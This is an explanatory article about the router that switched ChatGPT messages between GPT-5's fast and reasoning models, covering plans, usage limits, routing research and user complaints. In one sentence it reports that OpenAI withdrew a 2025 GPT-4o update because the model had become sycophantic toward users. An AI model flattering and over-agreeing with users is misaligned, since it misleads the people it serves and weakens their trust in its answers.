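# GPT-5's Model Router and Automatic Reasoning in ChatGPT

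## ChatGPT's models and plans before August 2025

GPT-5 is a group of language models that the American company OpenAI released on 7 August 2025 as the new default in its chatbot, ChatGPT, for all signed-in users. *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet* (Goldman, 2025) reports that about 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week at that point. Until then, ChatGPT had answered them with GPT-4o, which replies almost immediately, unless they chose another model. With GPT-5, a component that OpenAI calls the router sent each message either to a similarly quick model or to a slower one that works through a problem before answering, without users having to ask for the slower one. OpenAI removed this automatic switching from its Free and low-cost Go plans in December 2025, and from Plus and Pro in September 2026.

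OpenAI had usually given its slower, more capable models to a few people first and to more people later, a practice known as staged access. The launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 raises the question of whether that practice has ended. It also raises the question of how releasing a new AI system to so many people at once affects the harm it can do and what its developer can learn from how people use it.

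### Fast models and reasoning models

A fast model starts answering immediately. If asked what "force majeure" means in a rental contract, it will usually give a sound definition in a couple of seconds, because the question requires little more than recall. A reasoning model is a language model that its developer has trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. This helps with problems such as scheduling three people to cover five shifts when nobody may work two in a row and one of them is away on Wednesday. A first guess can easily break one of these rules, so a model that tries an arrangement, checks it and starts again is more likely to get it right.

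Reasoning takes time and computing power. In a test on live users, OpenAI (2025) measured an average response time of 7.7 seconds for o3-mini, a small reasoning model, and 10.16 seconds for the model it replaced. Both were faster than the larger o3, for which OpenAI told users to expect answers typically in under a minute. OpenAI recommended o3-pro, a version of o3 that works for longer, for questions worth a wait of a few minutes.

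Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users chose between two kinds of models with separate names. According to Sternlicht (2025) in *Here's everything in GPT-5 that's new and different*, the choice was between the "o" family for complicated research and the standard GPT models for quick results.

### The plans and the model picker in July 2025

ChatGPT had a Free plan and two paid plans for individuals, Plus and Pro. At GPT-5's launch, Beebom's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5, Makes It Free for All ChatGPT Users* gave their prices as $20 and $200 a month. Organisations could buy Team (later Business), Enterprise or Edu. OpenAI did not introduce the Go plan until 18 August 2025, eleven days after GPT-5, and at first offered it only in India, for ₹399 a month. Since April 2024, people had also been able to use ChatGPT without an account. The August switch to GPT-5 did not cover them; OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*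 date their move to GPT-5's fast model to 22 October 2025.

Subscribers chose a model manually from a menu called the model picker. The menu held up to eight models, and BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts* lists all of them as retired.

| Model | Kind | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Fast | All plans, as the default |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Fast | Paid plans in the picker; free users after reaching their GPT-4o limit |
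| GPT-4.1 | Fast | Plus, Pro and Team from 14 May 2025, Enterprise and Edu later |
| GPT-4.5 | Fast | Pro from 27 February 2025, other paid plans later |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | Paid plans in the picker; free users through a button |
| o4-mini-high | Reasoning | Paid plans |
| o3 | Reasoning | Plus, Pro and Team from 16 April 2025, Enterprise and Edu about a week later |
| o3-pro | Reasoning | Pro and Team from 10 June 2025, Enterprise and Edu a week later |

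The model names did little to help users choose. GPT-4.1 arrived in ChatGPT after GPT-4.5, and o4-mini was a smaller model than o3. Even with better names, subscribers would still have had to judge how hard a coding problem was before seeing any attempt at it, because OpenAI recommended GPT-4.1 as an alternative to o3 and o4-mini for "simpler, everyday coding needs". People who need help with a problem often struggle to judge its difficulty.

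When OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, it wrote in its *Model Release Notes* that it was working to let ChatGPT automatically choose the right model for each prompt. Sam Altman, the chief executive, promised this in a roadmap he posted on X in February 2025, writing, "We hate the model picker as much as you do" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman lays out plans for OpenAI's much-anticipated GPT-5*). GPT-5 would combine the GPT and "o" series into one system that would "know when to think for a long time or not".

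The roadmap also included unlimited chat with GPT-5 for free users "at the standard intelligence setting", subject to abuse thresholds, with a higher level of intelligence for Plus subscribers and a still higher one for Pro subscribers. Most of the roadmap changed. Altman had written that OpenAI would no longer ship o3 as a separate model, but it did so in April. He had also called GPT-4.5 the last model without a chain of thought, but GPT-4.1, which also lacked one, was added to ChatGPT in May. When GPT-5 launched, free users could use it only up to a limit, after which ChatGPT switched them to a smaller model. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI's launch announcement, described the difference between free and paid access as one of usage volume, though OpenAI reserved an extended version, GPT-5 pro, for its more expensive plans.

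Some users wanted to keep the model picker. Several objected to the plan in the early replies to *OpenAI Roadmap and characters*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. One wanted to know at every moment which model was answering, and did not want "a black box making these decisions for me". The same user expected that if one name covered several models of different strength, people comparing answers in public would no longer know what they were comparing. Another reply quoted users who had learned by experience which model to trust with which task. Forum regulars are not typical of ChatGPT's 700 million users, most of whom don't pay and didn't have the full picker. But the objection was reasonable, and OpenAI restored some manual choice within a week of GPT-5's launch.

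### Iterative deployment and staged access

OpenAI's general argument for releasing models to the public is called iterative deployment. The company releases a series of systems, each somewhat more capable than the last, and uses what happens to prepare for the next. *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI's statement of principles from early 2025, described this approach as "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles" and contrasted it with the company's earlier handling of GPT-2, a language model it had held back over fears of malicious use. In a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, OpenAI explained that it had once expected artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) to arrive in a single jump, and had treated weak systems with a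 caution out of proportion to their power. It now expected a continuous series of systems, and said the way to make the next one safe was "to learn from the current system". It expected releasing models to teach the company about safety and misuse and to "give society time to adapt to changes".

Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its own history in that statement. He also argued that the policy favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. If he is right about the second point, how widely a company first releases a model matters a lot, because much of the evidence will only emerge afterwards.

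This is where staged access helps. A developer can stage a release in several ways:

- by date, as when Enterprise and Edu customers got GPT-5 a week after the other plans;
- by plan, as with o3-pro;
- by quantity, as when OpenAI allowed subscribers 30 messages a week with o1-preview;
- by permission, as with GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research that OpenAI in 2026 offered to academic laboratories only after approving them.

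If a model has a fault that shows up once in 10,000 conversations, testers who hold a few hundred conversations will probably miss it. The first million conversations with real users will produce about a hundred cases, which may well be enough for the developer to notice the fault and correct it before many more people encounter it.

OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had given a limited group of its own staff a model built for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored access, again to a limited group. The company took the episode as support for iterative deployment, though it supports starting small at least as well.

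Iterative deployment concerns the order in which models are released, though, and doesn't require staging who gets each one. A company could release every model in a series to everybody on its first day and still learn from each before building the next. Companies also stage access for reasons unrelated to safety, since reasoning models are expensive to run and they can sell early access. When OpenAI first gave GPT-4.5 to Pro users in February, it called the release a research preview, meant to show the model's strengths and limits and the unexpected ways people would use it. Five days after the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI wrote in its release notes that GPT-4.5 was available only to Pro users "due to GPUs", the chips that run the models. Limited computing capacity and a desire to learn can both shape a release, so giving paying users access first doesn't by itself show which one set the order.

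OpenAI usually gave paying users its reasoning models first. It released o1-preview and o1-mini to Plus and Team subscribers on 12 September 2024, with weekly limits of 30 and 50 messages respectively. In April 2025 it gave o3 to Plus, Pro and Team subscribers, with Enterprise and Edu to follow. In June it gave o3-pro to Pro and Team subscribers. But free users could try two smaller models, o3-mini and o4-mini, from the day of their release, on 31 January and 16 April 2025 respectively.

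### What free users already had

Some coverage of GPT-5 omitted those two exceptions. Goldman wrote in the business magazine Fortune that the launch was "the first time free users will have access to one of its reasoning models", and The Decoder, a news site about AI, made the same claim. Both were wrong, because free users had gained access about six months earlier, when OpenAI released o3-mini. OpenAI told them that they could try the model by selecting "Reason" in the message box or by regenerating an answer, and it called this the first time it had made a reasoning model available to free users. Axios' *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy* (2025) also reported this as a first that day. The title refers to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose free reasoning model R1 had just drawn enormous attention.

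OpenAI gave no figure for how many o3-mini messages Free users could send, though Plus and Team subscribers had 150 a day and Pro subscribers had no limit. TechRadar guessed in *OpenAI responds to the DeepSeek buzz* that Free users would get a handful of queries an hour, in line with the limits on GPT-4o. Beebom put the limit at ten messages a day in *How to Use ChatGPT o3-mini for Free*, but that figure is best read as a rough indication. Free users got the model at medium reasoning effort, and only paying users could select the slower o3-mini-high.

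In April 2025, o4-mini replaced o3-mini. OpenAI's release notes describe the new models without dividing them by plan, but Neowin's *OpenAI announces o3 and o4-mini, its most capable models with state-of-the-art reasoning* reported that free users could try o4-mini by selecting "Think" when writing a message. Tech Monitor reported the same and added that the limits on every plan were unchanged. On 5 August, two days before GPT-5's release, OpenAI published two reasoning models that anyone could download and run on their own machines, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which mattered more to developers than to ordinary ChatGPT users.

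According to Engadget's *GPT-5 is here and it's free for everyone*, users previously had to select an option, by then labelled "Think Longer", to get a reasoning model, so most free users did not know that OpenAI had anything more capable. Engadget gave no figures, but the claim is plausible because the option promised a slower answer. Platformer's *GPT-5 is alive* similarly predicted that GPT-5 would "likely be the first exposure" to reasoning models for tens of millions of people. Free users had been able to select the option since January, but many may never have done so.

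From August, a free user could get a reasoning model without knowing that such models existed. The model was also bigger than o3-mini and o4-mini, which were built to be cheap to run. OpenAI had limited o3 to paying customers from its release in April until GPT-5 replaced it.

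## How the router chose between a fast and a reasoning model

When a signed-in user sent ChatGPT a question in August 2025, the router chose a model before the answer began. It could pick gpt-5-main, the fast model that replaced GPT-4o, or gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model that replaced o3. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports the new models' safety tests and safeguards, lists four inputs to this choice: the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the answer needed tools, and the user's explicit intent.

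OpenAI gave an example only for explicit intent: a user writing "think hard about this". The loan question is fairly complex, because interest, fees and the repayment date all affect the answer. It needs no tools unless the user also wants today's rates, which ChatGPT would have to look up on the web. Adding "think hard about this" would have counted in favour of the reasoning model, though OpenAI didn't say whether the phrase settled the choice or only influenced it.

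The router chose a model for each message, so a single conversation could contain answers from both models. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained in September 2025 that routing happened message by message and that a switch away from the default model was temporary (quoted in Willison, 2025). Turley was writing about safety routing, which moved sensitive messages to another model, but he compared it to the routing of messages that needed more thought. Users who had reached their usage limit got smaller fallback models.

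OpenAI described this arrangement as temporary and planned to combine the models into one "in the near future". Keeping models separate lets a developer upgrade one part of the system without disrupting the rest or retraining an entire giant model, as Robert Nishihara, a co-founder of the AI company Anyscale, pointed out in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025).

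### What OpenAI disclosed about the router

OpenAI trained the router continuously on what it called real signals, including when users switched models, how often they preferred one response to another, and measured correctness.

OpenAI never disclosed the router's architecture, the thresholds it used or how often it chose badly. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the architecture and the training methods among the details OpenAI did not disclose. The day after the launch, Altman mentioned changes to the router's "decision boundary", which in machine learning is the line between the cases a classifier puts in one category and those it puts in another. His wording suggests that OpenAI could adjust how readily the router chose the reasoning model, but he gave no numbers.

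The system card reports error rates for the two models separately. On prompts typical of ChatGPT use, gpt-5-main gave 44% fewer responses with a major factual error than GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking gave 78% fewer than o3. Users who relied on automatic switching got a mixture of the two models, and neither figure measures the error rate of that mixture. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking correctly answered 55% of the short factual questions in the SimpleQA test, and gpt-5-main answered 46%. Sending such a question to the fast model therefore lowered the chance of a correct answer by about nine percentage points.

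### When reasoning is worth its cost

OpenAI has not said what rule its router followed. Research on routing has a standard one, which is to use the reasoning model when the expected gain in answer quality is worth more than the added cost and delay. In symbols, a message should go to the reasoning model if

v × (q₁ − q₀) > (c₁ − c₀) + w × (t₁ − t₀)

Here q₁ and q₀ are the estimated chances that the reasoning model and the fast model will answer well, c₁ and c₀ are the costs of their answers, and t₁ and t₀ are the waiting times. v is the value of a good answer, and w is the penalty for each second of waiting.

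Suppose a good answer is worth 20 cents, reasoning costs one cent more, and the extra wait counts as another cent. Reasoning is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a good answer by more than ten percentage points. If the fast model already defined "force majeure" correctly 97% of the time, reasoning could add at most three points, so the router should use the fast model. Reasoning would be worthwhile for the loan question if it raised the chance from 60% to 90%.

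*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler version that leaves out delay. The router chooses the model with the highest q − λc, where λ sets how heavily cost (c) counts against quality (q). *Post-Reasoning* (2026) describes a router that estimates the gain from reasoning directly and uses reasoning only when the estimate exceeds a preset threshold or budget. In every version, whoever runs the router has to decide how much a better answer is worth. In ChatGPT, OpenAI made that decision and paid for the computing, while users bore the consequences of any wrong answers.

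The gain from reasoning varies widely between tasks. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scored 94.6% on a mathematics competition, the 2025 AIME, against 46.4% for the older fast model GPT-4.1. On a test that asked for detailed explanations of concepts, GPT-4.1 did slightly better, with errors in 0.7% of its factual claims against 1.0% for GPT-5. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in more than reasoning, but a router that sent requests for such explanations to the reasoning model would have wasted the extra computation.

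OpenAI charged developers $10 per million output tokens (word fragments) for both ChatGPT's fast model and its reasoning model. Judging by those prices, reasoning cost more mainly because the model wrote more, so response length is a fair measure of what routing can save. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes a model trained to choose between answering directly and reasoning at length. Its responses became 4.2 times shorter on easy school mathematics but only 1.1 times shorter on AIME problems, nearly all of which needed the reasoning. Accuracy stayed within one or two points of the version that always reasoned.

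The rule has an awkward consequence for the hardest questions. Wang, White and colleagues treat the chance of a correct answer as σ(θ − d), where θ is the model's capability, d is the question's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The gain from using a stronger model is then

σ(θ₁ − d) − σ(θ₂ − d)

and it peaks when the difficulty lies halfway between the two capabilities. Take a strong model with θ₁ = 2 and a weak one with θ₂ = 0. On a question of difficulty 1, their chances are 73% and 27%, a gain of 46 points. On a question of difficulty 4, they are 12% and 2%, so the gain is only ten points, because both models will probably fail.

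The same thing happened in tests on real models. When only a fifth of the questions could go to the stronger model, sending moderately hard ones gave 6.3 points more accuracy than sending the hardest. A router that follows the rule may therefore give the fast model the questions that users most want a strong model to attempt. Wang, White and colleagues think this is a defect of the rule, since people who learned that a weaker model had answered would ask the stronger one themselves. OpenAI listed complexity as an input, but it didn't say whether more complexity always made reasoning more likely.

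### Two kinds of routing error

A router can send an easy message to the reasoning model, which wastes time and money, or leave a hard one with the fast model, which risks a worse answer. For example, if 100 of 1,000 messages need reasoning, and the router sends 80% of those and 5% of the other 900 to the reasoning model, that model gets 80 + 45 = 125 messages. More than a third of them didn't need it, despite the low error rate on easy messages, because there are nine times as many easy messages as hard ones. The router also leaves 20 hard messages with the fast model.

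Suppose the operator makes the router stricter, so that it sends 60% of the hard messages and only 1% of the easy ones to the reasoning model.

| Router | Sent to reasoning model | Sent needlessly | Hard messages missed | Right choices per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setting | 125 | 45 | 20 | 935 |
| Stricter setting | 69 | 9 | 40 | 951 |
| No promotions at all | 0 | 0 | 100 | 900 |

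The stricter router is right more often overall and uses the reasoning model 45% less, but it misses twice as many hard messages. Even a router that never used the reasoning model would be right 90% of the time. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why users would have learned little from a single accuracy figure for ChatGPT's router. They would have needed both error rates and the share of messages that were hard.

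The scale matters too. At the original setting, every billion messages would include 20 million hard ones that only the fast model answered.

### How well other routers perform

One router design in *HRBench* (2026), a comparison of ways to switch reasoning on and off, is simple to build. It prompts a language model to rate a problem's difficulty and pick full thinking, no thinking, or thinking within a budget of up to 4,096 tokens. The model makes this choice with little or no reasoning, to keep it quick.

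Early results for routers that switch reasoning on and off were encouraging. In *When to Reason*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built one for vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, that classified each question by whether it needed reasoning. Compared with running the model directly, the router raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, by 10.2 percentage points and cut response time by 47.1% and token use by 48.5%.

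A year later, Wang, White and colleagues ran a harder test of six commercial routers, in 14 configurations, on 800 questions from 17 benchmarks, including coding, mathematics, office work and general knowledge. They compared each one with a router that randomly sent each question either to Google's cheap Gemini 3.7 Flash or to Anthropic's expensive Claude Opus 5, with the odds set so that its average cost matched that of the router under test. No commercial router beat the random one. The shortfalls ranged from 1.0 to 10.5 percentage points. The smallest, which was within the margin of error, came from a version of the vLLM router that the researchers had fitted to their own training questions.

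The two sets of results are compatible, because a router can easily improve on using one model for everything while doing no better than chance at telling questions apart. The choice of models also left very little to gain here, as Gemini 3.7 Flash scored within 1.6 points of Opus 5 at about 4% of the cost.

The commercial routers' choices were at most weakly related to how hard a question was. Most appeared to choose by the kind of question instead, and sent nearly all questions of one kind to the same model. If the difficult examples in a router's training data are mostly mathematics, it may learn to send all mathematics to the strong model, including trivial sums. OpenAI's router took the type of conversation as an input, so it could have learned a similar pattern, though nobody outside the company had the data to check.

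Better training may not fix this. Wang, White and colleagues built their own predictor of difficulty, and ten times as much training data did not improve its ability to rank questions within an unfamiliar category. They suspect that a question's wording doesn't contain enough information about its difficulty. *When to Think Deeply* (2026) makes a related criticism of routers that choose before any answer has been generated, because a quick draft can contain signs that it is wrong or malformed. In its proposed system, the fast model answers first, and the system then either releases that answer or replaces it with a slower one. All four inputs that OpenAI disclosed concern the conversation and the request, so ChatGPT's router seems to have worked without a draft.

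ChatGPT's router wasn't one of the six. It may appear to have been tested in an earlier comparison of 12 routers on 8,400 questions, *RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which included an entry called "GPT-5". *RouterArena* describes GPT-5 as having a built-in router and counts it among the commercial routers. The entry had the highest accuracy, 74.0%, at a cost of $14.02 per thousand questions, while Microsoft's Azure router scored 68.1% at $0.54.

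Lu and colleagues reached the commercial routers through an API, which lets a developer's software call a model directly. According to OpenAI, only ChatGPT had the router, and GPT-5 in the API was the reasoning model alone. The entry's 74.0% score also matches the one they give elsewhere for the single model gpt-5. A reasoning model writes a longer chain of thought when a problem is difficult, so the entry could spend six times as much on hard questions as on easy ones without a router.

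OpenAI also offered ChatGPT's fast model through the API as gpt-5-chat-latest, so researchers could measure how much better the reasoning model did on any message. To find out which model ChatGPT would choose, they would have had to send the message through ChatGPT itself and record which model replied.

Lu and colleagues rewrote 420 questions with paraphrases, synonyms and typing errors. Among the other routers they tested, the commercial ones and several academic ones often picked a different model for the new wording. ChatGPT's router would be worth checking for the same weakness. If it had it, two people with the same problem could have received answers of quite different quality because one of them typed carelessly.

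### What the training signals rewarded

OpenAI expected its training signals to improve the router over time. Whether they did depends on which routing mistakes users could notice. Users can easily tell when the router needlessly sends a message to the reasoning model, because they have to wait. But when it leaves a hard message with the fast model, they get a quick, fluent answer and may never learn that the reasoning model would have corrected it.

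When a subscriber got a poor quick answer and then chose the reasoning model by hand, OpenAI gained a useful example of a prompt the router should have sent to that model. But only people who suspected an error and knew that a better model existed would switch. Most free users had probably never chosen a reasoning model, so the switching data would have included few such examples from them.

Preference data has a different weakness, because people can easily judge whether an answer is friendly, well organised and quick, but have to work to check whether it's correct. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that people have learned to expect faster products to be better, which is often wrong for AI. If they brought that expectation to ChatGPT, their preferences would have trained the router to use the reasoning model less often than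 accuracy required.

The system card gives some evidence that correctness is hard to judge. To check an automatic grader of factual claims, OpenAI had people assess the same claims independently, and they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI's staff reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more factual errors than the people had. Someone comparing two answers about car loans is unlikely to be as thorough as people who were asked to check facts.

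In the spring of 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with and flatter its users. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores in training. It did not describe a similar correction for the router.

Measured correctness could have offset these biases. It works well for questions with definite answers, such as math problems or whether code runs, but it's much harder to apply to requests for advice or help with a letter. OpenAI didn't say how it measured correctness or how much weight it gave the measurements. If the measurements came mainly from test questions, the router would have learned about everyday conversations largely from what users clicked.

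While in use, any router also collects data only on how the chosen model did, not on how the other one would have done. A developer can get the missing data by running both models on a sample of messages and comparing the answers. OpenAI's preference rates may have come from such comparisons, though it gave no details.

Two of the commercial routers that Wang, White and colleagues tested also relied on live traffic. OpenRouter's router used data on which models its customers had called most often for similar tasks in the previous seven days, and it finished between 2.0 and 8.8 points behind the random router. OrcaRouter's adaptive mode, which adjusts its choices as traffic arrives, came last, 10.5 points behind. These are weak analogies, because OrcaRouter had only 1,000 questions to learn from and 187 models to choose among, whereas OpenAI's router had two main models and an enormous number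 of users. Still, the results give little reason to assume that a router will become accurate just from data on what people choose.

### The launch-day failure

The router broke on its first day. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) quotes Altman as saying on 8 August that the "autoswitcher" had been out of commission for part of the previous day, "and the result was GPT-5 seemed way dumber". He didn't say what happened to messages during the failure. Most likely, the fast model answered most or all of them, as in the last row of the table above, where every hard message is missed.

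In the full post, which Willison (2025) also reproduced, Altman wrote that OpenAI was adjusting the decision boundary as well as fixing the broken component, which "should help you get the right model more often". The fix alone would not have required that adjustment, so OpenAI evidently thought the router chose the wrong model too often even when it was working.

TechTalks' *OpenAI's GPT-5* (2025) reported on 9 August that many users thought the router chose the faster, less capable model too often, even for questions that would benefit from deeper reasoning. These complaints are anecdotal, and some must date from the hours when the router was down. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell which complaints were due to the outage and which to the router's normal choices, because ChatGPT did not yet show clearly which model had answered. For the same reason, people who tried GPT-5 that day and were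 disappointed could not tell whether they had reached its reasoning model.

### Disputes over opacity and cost

By the weekend after the launch, the objection raised early on in forums, that the choice of model was hidden, had become a common complaint. Goldman reported that many users felt they had lost control, and that some suspected OpenAI of deliberately deceiving them. Many had assumed that GPT-5 was a single model. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, a 2026 review of OpenAI's models, argues that the company's presentation deliberately left it unclear what counted as the model.

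The charge that OpenAI deliberately confused people is weak, because the company described the router near the top of its launch announcement and listed the separate models in the system card. People were still confused, and this made public comparisons of answers unreliable, as one forum user had predicted.

Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign whose laboratory studies routing, gave Goldman another explanation for inconsistent answers. He believed, but could not confirm, that the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models and combined their replies, introducing contradictions. OpenAI's description, in which the router chooses one model for each message, doesn't support this. Contradictions between answers to successive messages are easier to explain, because the router could send a follow-up question to a different model.

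OpenAI responded to the complaints about opacity within days. In his 8 August post, Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering and easier to start the reasoning model manually. Soon afterwards, The Decoder reported that users could hover over the "Regenerate" button to see which model had produced an answer. In September, Turley said that ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked. These changes helped users who wondered about a particular answer, but they did not explain why the router had made its choice. Users who didn't know that there were two models had no reason to look.

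Other critics thought the router's real purpose was to save money. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* described users' sense that an invisible picker now sent all their queries to cheaper, less capable models. Futurism's *Being Stingy Stings* repeated speculation from The Register, a technology news site, that GPT-5 was "less of an advancement and more of a way to save compute cost". Altman's post did not address the accusation. Before the launch, he had justified the router to reporters by calling the old model picker a "very confusing mess".

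Doug, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-5 Set the Stage for Ad Monetization and the SuperApp*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, agreed that routing could lower costs but expected OpenAI eventually to use it to make money from free users as well. The router would need only one more input, the commercial value of a question. ChatGPT could answer "Why is the sky blue?" as cheaply as possible and spend as much as $50 of computing on someone looking for a drink-driving lawyer, because the lawyer would pay for the referral. In the decision rule, v would then depend on what OpenAI could earn from an answer as well as how much the answer helped the user.

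Doug and colleagues were making a forecast, and commercial value is not among the four inputs that OpenAI disclosed. In *How Does GPT-5 Work?*, published in Where's Your Ed At, Ed Zitron, a persistent critic of the AI industry, doubted that even their account of the existing router reflected how GPT-5 worked at all. He conceded that OpenAI had not given them much help.

Whether the router saved money depends on which model a user had before. Subscribers who had used o3 for everything would have cost OpenAI less once the router began sending their simpler messages to a fast model, so the suspicion of cost-cutting is plausible in their case. Free users had mostly been getting GPT-4o, a fast model, so each message the router sent to a reasoning model probably cost OpenAI more. When OpenAI removed automatic switching from the Free and Go plans in December 2025, it gave those users what The Decoder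 called the fastest and cheapest model in its new series. If the router's main purpose had been to save money on free users, OpenAI could have given them only a fast model from the start.

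## What each plan received and how many people reached a reasoning model

From August 2025, anyone with a ChatGPT account could get an answer from GPT-5's reasoning model, but how often depended on their plan. OpenAI published the limits in a support document, which BGR summarised at launch. Free users could send GPT-5 ten messages every five hours, and could also send one message a day directly to GPT-5 Thinking, ChatGPT's name for the reasoning model. Neowin's *GPT-5 upgrade sparks backlash from ChatGPT Plus users over new usage limits* and PYMNTS's *5 Ways OpenAI’s GPT-5 Is Supercharging ChatGPT for Users* gave the same figures.

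OpenAI raised some limits within days, so the table shows both the original and the revised numbers.

| Plan | Access began | GPT-5 messages | GPT-5 Thinking, chosen by hand | After the limit | Models on offer at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 7–9 August | 10 every 5 hours | 1 a day | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5, with no model picker |
| Plus | 7–9 August | 80 every 3 hours, then 160 | 200 a week, then 3,000 | GPT-5 mini, and later GPT-5 Thinking mini | GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking |
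| Pro | 7–9 August | Unlimited | Unlimited | – | The same two, GPT-5 pro and older models |
| Team | 7–9 August | Unlimited | Unlimited, then 3,000 a week | Automatic reasoning continued | The same two, GPT-5 pro and older models |
| Enterprise and Edu | 12 August | Unlimited for Enterprise | – | – | GPT-5, and older models if administrators allowed them |

OpenAI still prohibited abuse of "unlimited" plans, such as reselling access or extracting data automatically. The Go plan, added later in August, included everything in Free plus more messages, though OpenAI didn't give a number in its announcement.

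### What the limits covered

The weekly limit of 3,000 messages affected only subscribers who selected the reasoning model themselves, such as programmers who wanted it for every question. Messages did not count towards the limit when the router chose the reasoning model automatically. Automatic reasoning continued even after a subscriber had reached the limit, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models*.

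It is less clear whether automatic switches counted toward free users' limit, because OpenAI exempted them from weekly limits and the free limit was daily. If they were exempt, all ten messages a free user could send in a five-hour period could have gone to the reasoning model; otherwise, free users could get only one reasoned answer a day. An exemption fits better with *GPT‑5 登場* (2025), the Chinese edition of OpenAI's launch announcement, which told all signed-in users that GPT-5 would apply reasoning whenever it would improve the answer.

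At launch, Plus subscribers could send GPT-5 about 13 times as many messages per hour as free users could. They could also send 200 messages a week directly to the reasoning model, compared with seven for free users.

Many Plus subscribers still thought 200 was too few, since it allowed only about 29 messages a day. Altman announced a significant increase on 10 August, TechRadar's *Sam Altman confirms ChatGPT Plus subscribers will have increased rate limit* reported. He said all limits would "shortly be higher than they were before gpt-5", which implies that some had been lower since the launch. Eric Mitchell, an OpenAI researcher, told Reddit users that the company "definitely" intended Plus subscribers to have "unlimited access to reasoning", PYMNTS reported.

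In its 12 August release notes, OpenAI gave the new limit as 3,000 messages a week, after which ChatGPT would switch to GPT-5 Thinking mini. That is about 430 messages a day, or about one every two minutes for 16 hours, so hardly anyone typing by hand would have reached it. The increase left less capacity for other uses. Altman said OpenAI would have to make "capacity tradeoffs", for example between ChatGPT and the API, or between existing users and new ones (Dataconomy reproduced his posts).

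Business customers had more control over which models their staff used. OpenAI let Team users keep GPT-4o, o3 and three other older models for 60 days, with the same limits as before. Enterprise and Edu administrators could turn on older models for their organisations, but using them consumed credits. On 3 October, OpenAI also began letting Enterprise customers on flexible pricing send messages that the router selected for reasoning to GPT-5 Thinking mini instead of the full reasoning model. This gave them some control over the trade-off between cost and quality, which OpenAI made for everyone else.

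The free limits of August 2025 no longer apply. In a 2026 version of its limits page, OpenAI gave no number for free users and said their limits could be "dynamic" and vary with factors such as market and system conditions. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, free users now get unlimited everyday text messages, subject to safeguards against abuse.

### When each group got access

OpenAI began giving GPT-5 to Free, Plus, Pro and Team users on 7 August. Altman wrote that day that it had reached 20% of paid users. More than 24 hours after the launch, 9to5Mac's *OpenAI keeps GPT-4o active and doubles GPT-5 usage for some users* (2025) reported that free and paid customers were still waiting. The site had been pleasantly surprised that OpenAI planned to include almost everyone from the start, because other models had gone to the highest-paying customers first.

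Altman attributed the delay to the size of the change and said API traffic had roughly doubled in a day (Willison quotes the post). OpenAI had finished the rollout to all four plans by 9 August, according to Blockchain.News' *OpenAI GPT-5 Rollout Now 100% Complete* (2025).

Full reasoning and the fallback models took longer to arrive. OpenAI had warned that full reasoning might take a few days to reach all free users, so some of them probably had GPT-5 without it at first. OpenAI had also announced at launch that mini versions would answer once users reached their limits, but on 9 August it was still planning to release them the following week. It isn't clear which model answered in the meantime.

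Axios' *ChatGPT unlocks its next level with OpenAI's major GPT-5 update* (2025) reported on launch day that Enterprise and Edu customers were due to get access the next week. OpenAI's release notes for those plans date their access to 12 August.

OpenAI moved people who used ChatGPT without an account to GPT-5 Instant, the fast model, only on 22 October, nearly eleven weeks after the launch. OpenAI did not mention access to the reasoning model in its announcement. In November it began replacing GPT-5 Instant with GPT-5.1 Instant, first for paying users and then for free and signed-out ones. The new model could do a little reasoning on harder questions, so signed-out users eventually got some reasoning, but in a lighter form and more than three months after everyone else.

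### Altman's figures on reasoning use

On 10 August, three days after the launch, Altman posted that "the percentage of users using reasoning models each day" had risen from less than 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus users.

These percentages are the share of people who reached a reasoning model on a given day, regardless of how much they used it. A free user who sent 30 messages in a day and got one reasoned answer counted the same as someone who got ten.

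Willison (2025) read the post as showing how few people had used the old model picker to upgrade from GPT-4o. The Plus figure is the more striking evidence, because Plus subscribers had three reasoning models in their menu and 93% of those using ChatGPT on a typical day chose none of them. Some will have used one on other days, and many had no hard questions to ask. But making the models available had clearly not been enough to get most subscribers to use them regularly.

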